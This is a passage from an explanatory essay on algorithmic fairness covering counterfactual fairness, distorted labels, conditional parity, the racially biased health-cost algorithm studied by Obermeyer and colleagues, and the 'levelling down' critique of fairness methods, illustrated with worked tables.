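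In this experiment, a computer assigned a number, S, to each record, so it is clear what changing S means, but it is much less clear what changing a person's race would mean.

### What would it mean to change only a person's race?

An editor who removes the snow from a photograph only has to decide what to put in its place. Anthis and Veitch use a hypothetical defendant, Bob, to show that changing a person's race involves many more decisions. Bob is Black, and a judge or a program has rated him as likely to reoffend because of where he has lived, his work history and his arrests. To imagine Bob as white, we have to decide whether he was born to white parents or whether the change goes back to his grandparents. We also have to decide whether he had the same schooling and grew up in the same mostly Black neighbourhood.

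Whether a program is counterfactually fair to someone can depend on what else would have been different if their race were different. Suppose a program rates everyone with three or more arrests as high-risk, and Bob has four. If a white Bob would have grown up in the same neighbourhood and had three arrests, his rating would be the same, so the program is counterfactually fair to Bob. If a white Bob would have grown up elsewhere and had one arrest, he would not have been rated high-risk, so the program is unfair to Bob.

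Anthis and Veitch leave these questions open. A more radical criticism is that no answer could be right, because race is not a separate part of a person that can vary while the rest stays fixed. On this view, being Black in the United States partly means having a certain social position, including where one's family could live and how police and employers respond. If the white Bob keeps that position, only his appearance has changed, which is not all there is to race. If he doesn't, we are comparing two people with different lives. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann made an argument of this kind in 2019.

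The best reply is that many questions about discrimination concern a single decision. An employer or a program responds to signs of race or sex, and those signs can change while the rest of an application stays the same. Such questions often arise in law. Anthis and Veitch cite *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the US Supreme Court applied a "but-for" test of whether the outcome would have been different if the protected trait had been different. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a death-penalty case, the Court held that a statistical disparity between races was not enough without evidence that race had played a part.

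Experiments can test whether a signal of ethnicity, such as a name, affects a decision. Kusner and Loftus describe one in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), which appears in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A researcher sends health professionals two patient profiles, one with a name common among Americans of Chinese descent and one with a name common among Americans of African descent. If the treatment recommendations are the same, the name is not a source of bias. But few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination.

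The reply therefore supports a weaker test than counterfactual fairness. A program that never receives names would pass the experiment even if it relied on arrest records that reflect years of unequal policing. Counterfactual fairness also covers those records, but it requires a model of how race shaped them, which raises the questions about Bob again. The developer has to specify which parts of a person's life the model changes.

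Using only features that S does not affect would avoid the problem, but there may be very few of them. Kusner and Loftus consider it a red flag when demographic traits influence nearly everything in the causal graph. They argue that an algorithm would then hide the problems in a system that needs fundamental change.

### When the attribute affects what the program predicts

Snow has no effect on an animal's species, but sex and race can be related to what a program should predict. *BaBE* (Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi, 2024) gives the example of genetic illnesses, where race or gender may directly affect how likely a person is to have the condition. Statistical parity assumes no such link.

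Suppose a disease affects 200 of 1,000 people in group A and 50 of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, a mark on a scan appears in 80 per cent of people with the disease and 20 per cent of people without it.

| People with the mark | Sick | Healthy | Share who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Group B | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Both groups | 200 | 350 | 36% |

A program that can't use the group estimates a 36 per cent chance of being sick for everybody with the mark, which is too low for group A and too high for group B. The calculation is the same as for snow behind a blurred animal, but a genetic risk will still be there when doctors use the program, so hiding the group would make the predictions permanently worse.

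An attribute can also distort the measurement. Binkyte and colleagues cite a study in which girls scored about 30 points lower than boys on the SAT, a US college admissions test, although they routinely get higher grades in school. The study attributes the gap to stress and test anxiety. A fair program would then need the applicant's sex to correct the score, as the car insurer needed the driver's race.

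Both effects can occur together, so Binkyte and colleagues try to remove the distortion while keeping any real difference. They start with data that include the true attribute, such as a thorough assessment of skill, and learn how the measurement depends on that attribute in each group. They then estimate how common each level of the attribute is in a new population, and use Bayes' rule to estimate each person's level. The results may or may not show a difference between the groups. The method assumes that the measurement works the same way in both populations, which would be false if, say, one school had trained its pupils to cope with test anxiety.

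### Which paths are unfair?

A disparity can also come from a variable that lies between the attribute and the decision. Binkyte and colleagues discuss a university that appears to be biased against women, when in fact women tend to apply to a more selective programme. These numbers are invented:

| Applicants admitted | Selective programme | Other programme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 16 of 80 (20%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |
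| Men | 4 of 20 (20%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |

The graph is sex → choice of programme → admission. The university fails statistical parity, but it meets conditional statistical parity:

Ŷ ⟂ S | E

E stands for the explanations we accept for a difference between groups. If we accept none, the definition is ordinary parity. If we accept all the features as explanations, it only requires that sex make no difference between applicants who are otherwise alike. *How to be fair?* describes these as the two extremes of the same definition.

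Whether the choice of programme belongs in E is an ethical question. People who agree on every arrow and every number can still disagree about whether the result is fair. Some may find it fair because they regard the programme as the applicants' own choice. Others may not, because they think that schools steered girls away from the other programme or that the university gives too few places to subjects women prefer. Jones and Glocker call such choices ethical assumptions. In the wolf example, the task determines what belongs in E, because anyone who asks for the species wants an answer about the animal.

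### A health programme that predicted costs

Many US health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, they use algorithms to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a widely used one. It was supposed to find the sickest patients, but it predicted the cost of their care. The case follows the model of distorted labels:

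illness → cost ← race

Illness is the fair score, Y*, and cost is the recorded label, Y. The arrow from race represents unequal access to care, which affects cost because a treatment that a patient never receives costs nothing.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The table gives yearly averages.

| | White patients | Black patients |
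|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic illnesses, but their care cost only 12 per cent more. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower. That figure must compare equally sick patients, because average spending on Black patients was higher.

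The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

Comparing the scores with the recorded label would not have exposed the problem. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that these Black patients had costs similar to those of healthier white patients. The score was therefore roughly calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness.

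Statistical parity would have been even more misleading. Black patients were 12 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those selected for extra help, so by that criterion the algorithm favoured them. According to NIHCM, a US health-policy foundation, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those selected rose to 46.5 per cent.

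Parity was unsuitable because illness itself was more common among Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues instead asked whether patients with the same score were equally sick, which tests calibration against Y*. They could do this because they had medical records as well as bills.

Cost was an understandable choice of label, since sicker people do tend to cost more to treat. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, quotes the researchers as saying that the bias "can arise from reasonable choices". The most direct remedy is to predict illness instead. If a developer has only cost data, leaving out some features can help, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows.

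They explain the idea with arrests. If two people have the same arrest record and one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences lead to the same record there. But the police are also more likely to arrest that person again, so a program that predicts arrests rates them as the higher risk. Including the neighbourhood therefore improves the prediction of arrests but worsens the prediction of crime. In general, a feature does harm if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is correlated with the recorded label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The true outcome is usually missing from the data, so the developer has to make an assumption about how the feature is correlated with it.

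Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then trained two models to predict costs, using an artificial version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used all 150 features. The other used only the 128 features about current health, leaving out past costs, race, sex and age. However many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and more Black patients.

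### Equality by making a group worse off

Making a classifier worse at recognising huskies in snow does not harm the huskies, but making one worse for a group of people can harm them, so it matters how a developer makes two groups equal. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many methods do this partly by "levelling down", which means making the better-off group worse off without helping anybody else.

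Their example is a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white patients will develop the disease, and the program flags 70 of the Black patients and 85 of the white patients. The developer can raise the 70 to 80 by having the program flag more Black patients with borderline predictions, but this also produces more false alarms. If any further false alarms would be unacceptable, the only way to close the remaining gap is to flag five fewer of these white patients. The program then misses five more cancers without benefiting any Black patient.

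The objection does not apply to every loss for a better-off group. In the health-cost case, places were limited, so each place a white patient lost went to a sicker Black patient.

Levelling down happens because developers usually ask for equality together with the highest possible accuracy. The changes that reduce accuracy least are to cases where the program is unsure, and both groups have such cases. Moving the groups towards each other therefore loses less accuracy than raising one to the level of the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In the results they present, the worse-off group improved and the better-off group got worse. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the losses were avoidable. They also cite a 2022 study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods for images reduced the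 gap in detection rates by lowering the average rate in every group. Developers can easily overlook these lower rates if they report only the size of the gap.

Philosophers have long debated the same objection to equality as an ideal. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, repeat an example in which ten people each need five units of food to survive, but there are only 40. If each person gets four units, everyone dies, while unequal shares could save eight. One reply is that hardly any egalitarian values equality alone, and anyone who also values welfare can reject the equal shares. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this, but they object that a program which optimises only for accuracy and a small gap between groups behaves as if nothing else mattered.

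Hertweck and colleagues defend group criteria differently. In their view, a group criterion tests whether a system's inevitable departures from a just distribution fall more heavily on one group, and doesn't set how much anyone should receive. This is a good defence of measuring the gap between groups, and Mittelstadt and colleagues also think such measurements give a useful warning. It is a weaker defence of training a program to close the gap, and Hertweck and colleagues concede that enforcing equality can still level down.

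Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead, such as detecting at least 80 per cent of cancers in each. This gives no reason to lower the rate for white patients from 85 to 80 per cent. But somebody has to choose the minimum, and a program that detects 100 per cent of cases in one group and 80 per cent in another would pass. Hertweck and colleagues point out that people who see such a difference as unjust will still want to test for equality. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* combines the two ideas by requiring equality and giving each group a baseline, which makes it impossible to achieve equality by making the better-off group worse off.

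Research on photographs already has a measure, worst-group accuracy, that doesn't reward levelling down, because making results worse for a better-served group can't raise it. For people, however, Hertweck and colleagues warn against looking only at the group with the lowest average, because the individuals who fare worst may belong to a group that does well on average.
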